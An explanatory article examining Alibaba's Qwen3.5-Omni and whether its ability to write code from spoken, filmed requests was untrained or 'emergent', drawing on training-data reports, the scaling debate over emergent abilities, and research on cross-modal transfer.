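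The same post promised a more detailed technical report on Qwen3.5, but it seems never to have appeared. *OmniReasoning* (2026), a September paper on reasoning over sound and video together, cites a technical report for Qwen3.5-Omni but only the launch post for Qwen3.5.

The nearest published account of the data is the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes an earlier model for text, images and video. The team trained that model on the code collections it had built for its text and coding models. It also added examples that paired pictures with code, some from public datasets and some that the team generated itself. They included:

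- screenshots of user interfaces, paired with web code that adapts to different screen sizes
- images, paired with the drawing instructions that reproduce them in the SVG format
- flowcharts, diagrams and typeset equations, paired with the code or markup for each
- programming questions with images, such as posts from the help site Stack Overflow

This is targeted training in turning pictures into code, and it worked well. On Design2Code, which asks a model to reproduce a web page from a screenshot, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 93.4 in its reasoning mode, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92.5. The team also used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with software that ran the code to check it.

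The video data in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* consists of captions, timestamped descriptions of events, and labels that follow objects and people through a clip. The report lists no examples that pair a video with code, but it does describe training on how apps behave, using recorded sequences of steps on phones, computers and websites. Such data could help a model work out which button leads to which page, as Qwen3.5-Omni did in Zhidx's test with the Xiaohongshu recording.

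Qwen3.5 probably reused at least some of Qwen3-VL's data, although the team hasn't said so and Qwen3.5-Omni didn't start from Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 came out within a few months of each other, and the team would have had little reason to discard data for a skill it was about to advertise.

### Adding sound

The team began by connecting the encoders to the language model. It had trained AuT, the audio encoder, on 40 million hours of recordings paired with text from Qwen3-ASR, its speech recognition model. About 70% of this material was in Chinese or English.

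In this first stage, the team kept the language model's weights fixed and trained the encoders separately on recordings and images paired with text. It first trained the adapters, small components that convert an encoder's output into the form the language model takes as input, and then the encoders. Because the language model couldn't change, the encoders had to learn to produce tokens that it could already use.

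The team then let all the weights change and trained the model on a much larger mixture. The shares in the table are calculated from the token counts in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*.

| Data in the general stage | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.92 | 21.4% |
| Audio | 1.99 | 46.4% |
| Images | 0.95 | 22.1% |
| Video without sound | 0.14 | 3.3% |
| Video with sound | 0.29 | 6.8% |
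| Total | 4.29 | 100% |

The team gives the total as "approximately 4 trillion". The four categories other than video with sound add up to exactly 4 trillion, so the team may have left that category out of the total. The team doesn't say how much of the text was code, or what kind of text accompanied the videos.

Examples in this stage could be up to 32,768 tokens long. At the picture quality in the timer example, that would fit about 50 seconds of video with sound and a 3,000-token web page. In the final stage of pre-training, the team raised the limit to the full 262,144 tokens and used a larger share of long recordings. The team says its experiments showed that this greatly improved the model's handling of long inputs, but doesn't say how many tokens this stage used in total.

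### What the recordings may have contained

The team also says it trained the model on more than 100 million hours of "audio-visual" material. The token counts make it very unlikely that all of this was video.

Most of the 100 million hours were probably plain sound recordings. An hour of sound takes 22,500 tokens, so the 1.99 trillion audio tokens would cover about 88 million hours. The 0.29 trillion tokens of video with sound would cover only about 13 million hours even if they contained no pictures. Pictures take up most of the tokens in a video, so the real figure must be much lower. It would be about 134,000 hours at the quality in the timer example, or about 1.4 million at the lower quality that Alibaba's service uses for hour-long files. The video total could be higher than these two estimates, because the team may have compressed its training videos even more and the final stage added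 an unknown amount.

Several hundred thousand hours of video could easily include programming lessons, in which someone types code on screen and explains it aloud. This is an inference, because the team hasn't published a list of its sources. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* names "instructional content" among that model's video sources, and programming is a popular subject for instructional videos. Even if only one hour in a thousand came from such lessons, which is a guess, the general stage would have included between 130 and 1,400 hours of them.

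What the model could learn from these lessons depends on the text paired with them. Suppose a teacher says "now we add a start button" while typing the code for one. The model learns to recognise the teacher's words if the text is a transcript, to describe someone programming if it is a caption, and to copy visible code if it includes the code on the screen. In Alibaba's sketch demo, the model has to compose the code because the finished code isn't visible anywhere. A lesson would closely match the demo only if its text contained code that appeared later in the recording or not at all.

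Lessons could still help indirectly, because they link spoken phrases such as "round the corners" or "put it in a sidebar" with changes on a screen. These phrases were already in the text the model was trained on, so the model may not have needed the lessons for this.

### Learning to answer spoken requests

After pre-training, the team trained the Thinker in three further stages. In the first, the team trained separate teacher models to specialise in particular fields, including coding, reasoning, vision and audio. Each teacher had supervised training on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning. In a form of distillation, the teachers then generated training data in their own fields, and the team trained a single model on it.

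Qwen3.5-Omni did have targeted training in writing code. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists the coding teacher under "text-related tasks", which suggests that it learned by answering typed requests. The team says it built every teacher from the Qwen3.5 base model. According to Alibaba, Qwen3.5 takes in text, images and video, but not sound. The team must therefore have added an audio encoder for the audio teacher, but it would have had no obvious reason to add one for the coding teacher.

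At the end of this stage, the model gave noticeably worse answers to spoken requests than to typed ones. To address this, the team used what it calls on-policy distillation. It collected requests in matching typed and spoken versions, had the model answer each typed version, and used that answer as the target for the spoken one. "On-policy" means that the targets come from the model itself rather than from a separate teacher.

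For example, suppose the typed request is "make a web page with a countdown timer". The model writes an answer *y*, made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The model then receives only *a*, a recording of someone saying the same thing, and training adjusts its weights to make *y* more likely. The usual way to do this is to minimise the following sum over all the tokens in the answer (the team hasn't published its exact formula):

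*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *a*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the target answer, given the recording and the earlier tokens. If the next token in the code is "start" and *p* is 0.3, that token adds 1.20 to the sum. If training raises *p* to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. Over many pairs, the model learns to respond to a spoken request as it would to the typed one.

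The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* uses the same name for a somewhat different method, in which a smaller model writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities closer to those of a stronger teacher. Qwen3.5-Omni effectively acts as its own teacher, with typed text as the easier input.

This stage is the closest documented training to Audio-Visual Vibe Coding. If the pairs included coding requests, the team trained the model directly to write code from speech. The report doesn't say whether the pairs included any. It says the gap was largest in "speech dialogue", and lists fluency, reasoning and task completion as the strengths of the typed answers. Many typed coding requests would be hard to use because they contain long pieces of code that nobody would read aloud. But requests for a simple web page or game are easy to speak, and a team that wanted its voice assistant to be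 as useful as its text assistant could well have included some.

The report describes these requests as pairs of audio and text and doesn't mention video. If the team had also attached a video to both versions of a request, the training could have matched the demos exactly. A typed request to build the app in a clip would produce code, and that code would become the training target for the same clip with a spoken request. Nothing in the report suggests that the team did this for coding, but the description is too short to rule it out.

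The last stage used reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations. The team had noticed that the model sometimes switched language unprompted, changed its persona, or followed instructions less well as a conversation went on, so they rewarded it for avoiding these problems. This may have helped in Wallstreetcn's test, where the model kept earlier changes to a web page while making new ones. The team doesn't list working code among the aims of these rewards.

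### Which parts of the task had training

Audio-Visual Vibe Coding combines several skills, and the published record is much better for some than for others.

| Skill | Documented training | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Yes: a specialist coding teacher, on top of the coding ability of Qwen3.5 | How much of the data was code |
| Picture to code | Yes for Qwen3-VL; for Qwen3.5, Alibaba advertised the skill without listing the data | Whether the team trained it again for Qwen3.5-Omni |
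| Silent video to code | None | Whether Qwen3.5 could already do it |
| Speech to answer | Yes: on-policy distillation | Whether the spoken requests included coding |
| Video with sound to text | Yes: 0.29 trillion tokens in the general stage | What the text contained |
| Speech with video to code | None | Whether the mixed conversations in post-training included it |

The two skills without documented training both involve writing code from video. Writing code from a filmed sketch is much like writing it from a picture, but writing it from a recording of a game or an app in use is less similar. Qwen3.5 could process video and write code, so it may have been able to do some of this before the team added sound.

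The bottom row is the only one that describes the whole task. The team lists "mixed-modality conversational data" in its summary of the post-training data, alongside text, visual and audio conversations. That category could include anything from questions about a film clip to spoken requests for a web page. The blank in the table therefore means only that the team hasn't described such training, which may still have happened.

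### What "not specifically trained" could mean

The Decoder wrote that the skill "wasn't specifically trained". This could mean that the training data contained no examples of the task, that nobody made a dataset for it, or that nobody intended to teach it. Even if nobody made a dataset, a huge collection of videos could include a few examples by accident, and a team could still hope the model would learn the skill.

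The claim that the data contained no examples is the closest to The Decoder's headline and the hardest to defend. To support it, the team would have to know what was in hundreds of thousands of hours of video and in all the post-training conversations, which it has never claimed to know. The claim is probably false if a narrated programming lesson counts as an example. It might be true if an example has to be a spoken and filmed request followed by a complete program, because people rarely publish such recordings.

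"No targeted training" usually means that nobody made a dataset or rewards for the task. This is probably true of Qwen3.5-Omni, though the evidence is thin. The team writes that it "observed" the ability, which would be misleading if it had deliberately collected thousands of examples. A team that had built such a dataset would also normally have set some of it aside as a test and reported a score, but this team reported none. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists no such dataset, but this is weak evidence because it barely describes any datasets.

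However, this version of the claim allows a lot of related training. The team could have trained the model to write code from typed requests, screenshots and spoken requests without training it specifically to write code from speech combined with video. Most of this related training is documented or likely. With it, the model would only have had to combine these skills.

Only the team can know whether it intended to teach the skill. The Decoder reports that the team called the ability unexpected, and there is no direct evidence against this. But the team wanted spoken requests to work as well as typed ones, and code is among the most common things people ask these models for. It also designed Qwen3.5-Omni to take actions such as searching the web and calling outside software. A team with those aims would probably have expected the model to produce code from a filmed sketch, though it might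 have been surprised by how well the model did so.

Several groups within Alibaba also contributed to the model, so the people who reported the surprise may not have chosen all the data. The Decoder mentions separate leads for the coding models, for post-training, and for Qwen3.5 and its vision work, all of whom had recently left. If the vision group had put sketches and screen recordings in Qwen3.5's training data, the omnimodal group could honestly have seen the result as unplanned.

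### What would settle it

The team hasn't published a data audit, which would search the training material for examples of this skill. It also hasn't published an ablation for the skill, which would repeat the training without one part and measure what the model loses.

Alibaba could audit the training data fairly easily, since software can recognise code by its brackets, tags and keywords. The team could search for every example with sound in the input and code in the target answer, then check which also had video. It would only need to search the data for the omnimodal stages, because Qwen3.5 couldn't take in sound. The team already runs comparable checks for other reasons. For Qwen3-VL, it discarded maths problems that a text-only model could solve, so that the rest would require the picture.

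Testing the model at different points in its training would also take little compute, provided the team kept copies of the weights. The team could give each copy the same hundred filmed requests and count how many of the resulting programs worked. If the model could already do the task before on-policy distillation, the spoken training pairs weren't necessary for it. If the ability appeared only afterwards, the next step would be to remove any coding requests from those pairs and repeat that stage. Removing the videos with sound from pre-training would take far more compute, because the team would have to repeat a stage of more than 4 trillion tokens, though it could try this first with a smaller model.

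Without these tests, the team's own explanation is a guess. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* suggests in its conclusion that larger-scale omnimodal training produced the model's new abilities, but in its introduction it credits five technical upgrades. Two of these concern only how the Talker produces speech, so they can't explain why the Thinker writes better code. Scale may well have helped, but the team also started with the weights of a model that could turn sketches into code and trained it to treat speech like typed text. That might have been enough without the extra scale.

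## Was the ability new, and was it emergent?

When Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni, other models had been writing code from pictures for three years and from video for almost a year. Alibaba's demonstrations replaced the typed request with a spoken one. It is harder to assess whether the ability was "emergent", because in its common technical sense the word describes a difference between smaller and larger models, and the Qwen team hasn't published such a comparison.

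### Code from pictures and video before 2026

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 turning a hand-drawn sketch into a website when it released the model on 14 March 2023. *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* (Capelouto, 2023) describes how Greg Brockman, the company's president, sketched a simple page in a notebook and photographed it with a phone. GPT-4 converted the photo into HTML and JavaScript. Alibaba's sketch demo was much the same task, but with video and spoken instructions. Capelouto's article doesn't cover how OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for the task.

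Researchers then began building datasets for this kind of task. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists two large collections of synthetic screenshots paired with code, WebSight and Web2Code, and two that draw on real websites, Design2Code and WebCode2M. It defines the basic task as turning a picture and a typed description into a program, and the definition doesn't include speech.

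Google moved from pictures to video in May 2025. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) listed "video to code" among the new model's uses and explained it as better video understanding combined with coding. The main example was Video to Learning App, which turns a YouTube video into an interactive lesson. Three days later, *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* (Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić, 2025) explained the steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the video's address and a typed prompt about how to analyse it, and writes a detailed specification for an app. The software then sends that specification back to the model, which writes the code.

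In another of Google's examples, which took only one step, Baddepudi and colleagues gave the model a video about Project Astra, Google's prototype AI assistant, and a one-sentence typed request to animate the landmarks in it. The model wrote the animation in p5.js, a JavaScript drawing library, and put the landmarks in the same order as the video. Later that month, Google (2025) advertised that its AI Studio site could generate web apps from "text, image, or video prompts".

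Baddepudi and colleagues at Google also claim a first, describing Gemini 2.5 as the earliest natively multimodal model to use audio-visual information "seamlessly with code". Neither post about the model says whether Google trained it on videos paired with programs, and neither describes the skill as emergent.

The closest precedent within Alibaba is Qwen3-Omni, Qwen3.5-Omni's direct predecessor. Qwen published worked examples for it, including one in which the user sets a task aloud over video and another in which speech triggers a function call. Function calls are structured text, so Qwen3-Omni could already turn speech into text that software can run, at least in small amounts. None of the listed examples involves writing a program. For the older Qwen2.5-Omni, there is only SitePoint's untested guide.

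| Date | Model | What went in | What came out | What the maker said about training for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A photo of a sketch | A web page | Nothing in Capelouto's account |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A YouTube video and a typed prompt | A learning app, by way of a written specification | Nothing; Google credited video understanding combined with coding |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A video and one typed sentence | A p5.js animation | Nothing |
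| September 2025 | Qwen3-Omni | Spoken tasks, with or without video | Answers and function calls | Not applicable, since no example asks for a program |
| March 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni | A video with a spoken description | A web page and a Snake game | "Emergent" |

### What Qwen3.5-Omni added

In Google's examples, the user typed what the model should make, and the video was only source material. In Alibaba's sketch demo, as Lee describes it, the request was in the recording itself. This is somewhat harder because the model has to work out which words are instructions. For example, "press the red button" in a YouTube lecture is part of the lesson, while "this one starts the countdown", said by the person filming the kitchen timer sketch, is an instruction to the model.

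This is a real but small addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro could already use a video's soundtrack. Baddepudi and colleagues report that it used both sound and pictures to find 16 product presentations in a ten-minute keynote recording. Someone who filmed a sketch and described the app aloud in May 2025 might well have got working code from it. Google didn't demonstrate this, so Alibaba may have been the first large company to show the ability, even though Gemini may already have had it.

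The abstract of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* makes the broader claim that the capability is new "in omnimodal models". This is hard to defend unless "audio-visual instructions" means only instructions spoken in the recording. The report's introduction cites Google's Gemini 2.5 paper as an example of a natively omnimodal system, so the team knew about that model. The report also compares Qwen3.5-Omni with Gemini 3.1 Pro on dozens of tests, but not on this task.

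The narrower claim, that Qwen3.5-Omni gained an ability Qwen3-Omni lacked, is more plausible. Qwen3-Omni had 30 billion parameters, against hundreds of billions for the new model, and it started from an older language model. But the team hasn't published a failed attempt by Qwen3-Omni either, and some failures would be due to its context limit rather than its programming ability. The Decoder gives that limit as 32,000 tokens, and the one-minute timer video would take about 36,000 at the picture quality of Alibaba's current service.

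Outsiders can check this claim because Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni's weights. A 30-second version of the timer video would take about 18,000 tokens, leaving plenty of room for a 3,000-token page. The Qwen team says a clip of that length needs at least about 89 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than one 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU has. A university lab could run the test in an afternoon. If Qwen3-Omni produced a working timer, the ability would be older than the Qwen team says.

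### The technical meaning of "emergent"

In the most widely used definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against scale, the line stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. Extending the line from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

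Wei and colleagues measure scale mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations before their scores rose. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on the family of models as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower it.

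The Word in Context test, one of their examples, shows why researchers took the idea seriously. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the basic design was at fault. Google later scaled the same general design to 540 billion parameters in PaLM, and that was enough to get above-chance results.

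### The objection about scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that steadily gets more of each answer right can seem to improve suddenly.

Suppose a program has 20 steps that all have to be right, such as using the same name for a button throughout and stopping the countdown at zero. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole program works with probability *p*²⁰.

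| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole program works | Chance that 20 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 of 20 | 1% | 79% |
| 0.90 | 18 of 20 | 12% | 7% |
| 0.97 | 19.4 of 20 | 54% | Almost zero |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy on each step rises by about a fifth, while the success rate for whole programs rises almost 50-fold. The weakest model would get 16 out of 20 steps right, but someone who tried it 20 times would probably see only failures and conclude that it lacked the ability.

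Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scale with a simple model. They assume that a model's average error on each token, measured as cross-entropy loss, falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^α

Here *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so a larger *N* gives a smaller loss. The probability of getting one token right is *e* raised to the power of minus the loss. The probability of getting all *K* tokens of an answer right is that number raised to the power *K*. This probability changes smoothly with *N*, but for long answers it stays near zero over a wide range of *N* and then climbs steeply.

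"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. Scoring the same answers by how many digits needed correcting showed gradual improvement with size. On a larger set of problems, even the smallest model got more answers right than chance would predict.

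Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues had taken many of their examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required the output to match the target text exactly, and the other gave a point only if the model's top choice was the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately made a gradual skill look sudden by applying a harsh scoring rule to small networks that reconstruct pictures.

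Code is especially open to this objection because people usually judge it by whether it works. One missing bracket can stop a React app from building. But browsers skip many errors in plain HTML and display what they can, so a flawed page may still look fine in a demo. The steps also aren't independent. A model that mishears "countdown" may get five related steps wrong at once. For the same average accuracy, clustered errors make perfect programs more common than the table suggests, so the rise is less steep.

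The rise still matters despite the objection, because users care whether the program works, and 54% is far more useful than 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a graded score might have let developers predict the ability, but as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, they don't tell researchers to stop using all-or-nothing scores.

### Replies and newer work

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They wrote that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved in small models while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this at best an incomplete explanation, because sharp rises also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where errors can't compound over many tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit for raising its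 confidence in the right option from 10% to 40%.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests that reply. It compares models by pre-training loss instead of size, using copies saved at different points in training. On two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. The same turning point appeared with two graded scores, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The paper therefore proposes defining an emergent ability as one that appears only in models with lower pre-training loss.

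This is good evidence that scoring can't explain every case. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results, so whether scoring explains a jump seems to depend on the task and the model.

Theory also suggests that some thresholds are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a model can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever scoring rule is used. This proves that thresholds can exist, but the problem is artificial, and we can infer little from it about web pages, which a model can build up over thousands of tokens.

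Since 2025, some researchers have looked for sudden changes inside the models instead of in their test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores, but reports abrupt changes in small models even with continuous internal measurements. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), favours a stricter standard from the complexity researchers Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, under which a sudden jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Researchers should instead find a simple internal mechanism that explains the ability, and show that changing the mechanism changes the behaviour.

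Krakauer and colleagues set this strict standard because language models learn from very rich data. Each bird in a flock follows simple rules, so the flock's complex patterns must come from the birds' interaction. A language model, however, is trained on millions of programs. When it writes a good one, it may have reorganised what it learned in some new way or may just be blending training examples, and the output alone doesn't show which. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued haven't been tested against this standard.

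*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, lists specialised coding tasks among its examples of emergent abilities and notes that researchers still dispute how sudden such abilities are.

### Applying the definitions to Qwen3.5-Omni

To show that Audio-Visual Vibe Coding is emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues, the Qwen team would need to give the same filmed requests to models of different sizes, most obviously Light, Flash, Plus and Qwen3-Omni. To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, it would also need a graded score. For the timer sketch, that could be a list of 20 checks, such as whether the page loads, whether it has three buttons and whether the left-hand one starts the countdown. The team could then report the average number of checks passed and the share of pages that passed them all.

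The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* contains neither score for any of the four models, but it gives results for Flash and Plus on some of the skills that the task combines. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, Flash scored 56.6 and Plus scored 65.6. On Qualcomm IVD's spoken questions about video, Flash scored 66.3 and Plus scored 68.5. Flash is close enough to Plus on both tests that it probably has some ability to write code from a filmed request. It might still produce far fewer working programs, as the 20-step example shows, but that would be a difference in reliability rather than an ability appearing from nothing.

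If Qwen3-Omni failed every request and Plus succeeded, the reason could be size, starting weights, training data, context limit or post-training, because the two models differ in all of these. Flash and Plus make a fairer comparison because they belong to the same generation. The team mentions a "substantial scale difference" between them but doesn't say how many parameters either has.

Four models would also be too few to show the shape of the curve. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) had the same problem with its four model configurations. A more flexible curve could have fitted the four points too closely, so it used a straight line and treated departures from the line as a possible sign of emergence. Alibaba could get many more points by testing copies of the model saved during training, as the study of pre-training loss did.

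Outsiders can't apply the stricter standard that Berti and colleagues favour, because Alibaba hasn't released the weights. Their survey also deliberately excludes models that work with pictures, so it offers no ready-made comparison for this case.

### Sudden or unplanned?

People also use "emergent" for something nobody planned. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the word has many informal meanings, and Berti and colleagues say the media often use it for an ability that a model picks up implicitly during pre-training, without direct training on the task. In this sense, whether an ability is emergent depends on what the developers did and expected, and doesn't require a threshold or even a smaller model to compare with.

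The Qwen team's wording fits this second meaning much better. The team says it "observed" the ability, and doesn't mention a size at which the ability appeared or say that Flash lacks it. The only hint of the technical meaning is the team's suggestion that scaling up omnimodal training produced the model's new abilities. But so much else changed at the same time that size may not have been the cause.

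Even the media's use of "emergent" may not fit exactly, because it implies that the skill came from pre-training. Qwen3.5-Omni may have learned part of the skill later, when the team trained it to answer spoken requests as it would answer typed ones.

An ability can appear suddenly even when researchers planned it. Wei and colleagues give the example of models trained to write out intermediate steps when adding eight-digit numbers. The researchers intended the training to improve addition, but it helped only in models with about 40 million parameters or more, so Wei and colleagues count the effect as emergent. Unplanned abilities can also improve gradually, as GPT-3's arithmetic did with size when Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that gives partial credit. GPT-3's developers hadn't set out to make it do arithmetic.

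A scaling test on the Qwen models therefore couldn't show whether the team had trained for the task. If Plus succeeded where Light and Flash failed completely, the cause might still be training examples that only the largest model could learn from. If performance improved smoothly with size across all three, the skill could still have surprised the team.

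## Why can a skill learned from text work with speech and video?

Qwen3.5-Omni learned to code largely from text, but in the demonstrations it followed instructions given in speech and video. The leading explanation is that its encoders convert sound and pictures into a form that the language model can process much like text. If a spoken request for a countdown timer produces nearly the same internal numbers as a typed one, the model can apply the coding skill it already has. Researchers call it cross-modal transfer when a skill learned with one kind of input works with another.

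The evidence that skills learned from text transfer to other inputs is fairly good for speech and simple pictures, but more mixed for tasks that combine several skills. Even with speech, the transfer is often incomplete.

### Shared representations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each of its layers updates in turn. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the middle layers form similar representations for inputs with similar meanings, whether they arrive as English, Chinese, code, pictures or sound. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses.

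In a test on 1,000 captioned photos, two models, LLaVA and Chameleon, had more similar internal representations for a photo and its own caption than for a photo and other captions. An audio model, SALMONN, showed the same pattern with sound clips and labels such as "duck quacking". LLaVA and Chameleon developed this similarity just by learning to predict the next token, without being trained specifically to match pictures with captions, as some models are.

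Code seems to share the same space. Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the last layer's numbers into a word and applies it to earlier layers. When Llama-2, a text model, read a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", its middle layers gave more weight to the English word "and", which a person would use to continue a list in a sentence. The last layers then produced the next piece of code. So the model seems to have processed the code partly as ordinary language, which would help it turn a description into code.

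Similar representations might still not affect the model's output, so Wu and colleagues changed the representations to see whether the output changed too. They showed Chameleon a picture with two colours, then replaced the internal numbers for one colour with numbers derived from the English word for a third. At the best layer, the model named the new colour, and still named the unchanged one correctly, in more than 80% of 48 cases. In Llama-2, they used the English words "start" and "end" to change how the model completed a Python command, and succeeded in up to 67% of 159 cases.

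These results are strong but cover only very simple concepts. Even without intervention, Chameleon couldn't reliably recognise colours beyond the four in the test or answer questions about where the colours were. Turning a filmed sketch into a page requires much more, such as telling the left-hand box from the right-hand one. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reports that LLaVA uses similar internal features for an object in a photo and the same object in text, but calls this a qualitative observation that needs further checking.

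### How speech becomes something like text

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, looked for text inside models that take in and produce speech. The models' training included sentences that switch between speech and text midway, but no transcription tasks. The researchers played them 282 short prompts, such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is", and used the logit lens to check whether the written form of each spoken word was among the ten most likely tokens in any layer.

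In the main model, it did for 62% of the words. On 2,100 recordings of natural speech, the figure was 72%. The model's early layers worked mostly with speech tokens, its middle layers shifted to text, and its last few layers went back to speech to produce the answer. In the example about the United Kingdom, "London" appeared in the middle layers although nobody had said it.

Sternberg and colleagues also trained versions of the model on different data to find the cause. A version that started from a text model and learned from the switching sentences recovered 49% of the words. Without those sentences, the model recovered 4%, even though its training still included both speech and text. With the sentences but random starting weights, it recovered about 2%. The model therefore needed both prior knowledge of text and data that connected speech to it. More of this data didn't always help. When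 switching sentences made up five-sixths of the training, the model recovered only 3%.

Qwen3.5-Omni met both conditions, since it started from Qwen3.5 and its audio encoder learned from recordings paired with text. This pairing links speech to text much more directly than anything the models in this study had, so the model's middle layers very likely contain something close to a transcript. Outsiders can't check this without the weights.

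Models with more text information in their middle layers also tended to answer more spoken factual questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This correlation doesn't show that the text information caused the better answers. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested that directly by erasing the text information from two speech models, Ultravox and Alibaba's older Qwen2-Audio, as they answered. Ultravox's accuracy at sorting spoken news stories into four topics fell from 83% to 0%. Erasing an equally large but random part of the representation lowered it only to 79%.

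The fall to zero is suspicious because guessing among four topics would give about 25%. Billa applied the erasure both while the models were processing the speech and while they were writing their answers, so it may have damaged their ability to write anything usable. In a test that avoids this problem, Billa gave written transcripts of the same stories to Llama-3.1-8B, the language model inside Ultravox. When Llama and Ultravox both got a topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. This would be expected if Ultravox turns speech into something like text and then uses the language model's existing skills, including their flaws.

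### Training on text, testing on sound and video

If this account is right, developers should be able to improve how well a model handles sound and video by training it only on text. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an earlier model in the same family as Qwen3.5-Omni. The researchers trained it to use tools over several steps, first on 16,000 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks, all in text. They then tested it on OmniGAIA, which requires a model to use tools and combine evidence from different kinds of input.

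Text-only training raised the score from 3.6 to 13.1. Training on omnimodal examples instead raised it to 13.3, so text-only training achieved about 98% of that gain. This is probably the closest published parallel to Qwen's claim, because tool use, like coding, requires producing exact text that software can run. But 13.1 is low, far below Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's 57.2, and transfer may work less well on the harder tasks that this small model fails. *X-Reasoner* (2025) similarly reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in text alone improved its answers to questions about images.

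Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, went further and transferred the ability to follow instructions without any training on spoken instructions. They started with two versions of Qwen3-8B, a text model: the base version, before post-training, and the finished version, which follows instructions. They trained a copy of the base version on about 30,000 hours of speech and then combined the weights of all three:

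θ(combined) = θ(base) + 0.85 × [θ(speech) − θ(base)] + [θ(instruct) − θ(base)]

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. The calculation starts with the base weights, then adds 85% of the change from speech training and all of the change from instruction training. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the base version, 0.60 after speech training and 0.45 in the version that follows instructions, the combined value is 0.50 + 0.085 − 0.05 = 0.535.

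The combined model answered 87% of spoken questions correctly on OpenbookQA, a science quiz, while the ordinary text model scored 83% when given a transcript. The combined model receives tokens for pitch, length and loudness, but it also receives the full text of the user's speech from an outside transcriber. It could answer most quiz questions from that text alone, which makes its score less impressive.

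A better test was to ask which word a speaker had stressed, which a transcript doesn't show. The speech training had included descriptions that mentioned stressed words, but no questions about them. The combined model could still answer these questions, with an F1 score (a measure lowered by both missed words and false alarms) of 61. The best of the other systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio, scored 43. However, Du and colleagues had to start the model's reasoning with the words "Based on the prosody". Without this prompt, the model didn't reliably use the skill and tended to guess from the text which word a speaker ought to stress.

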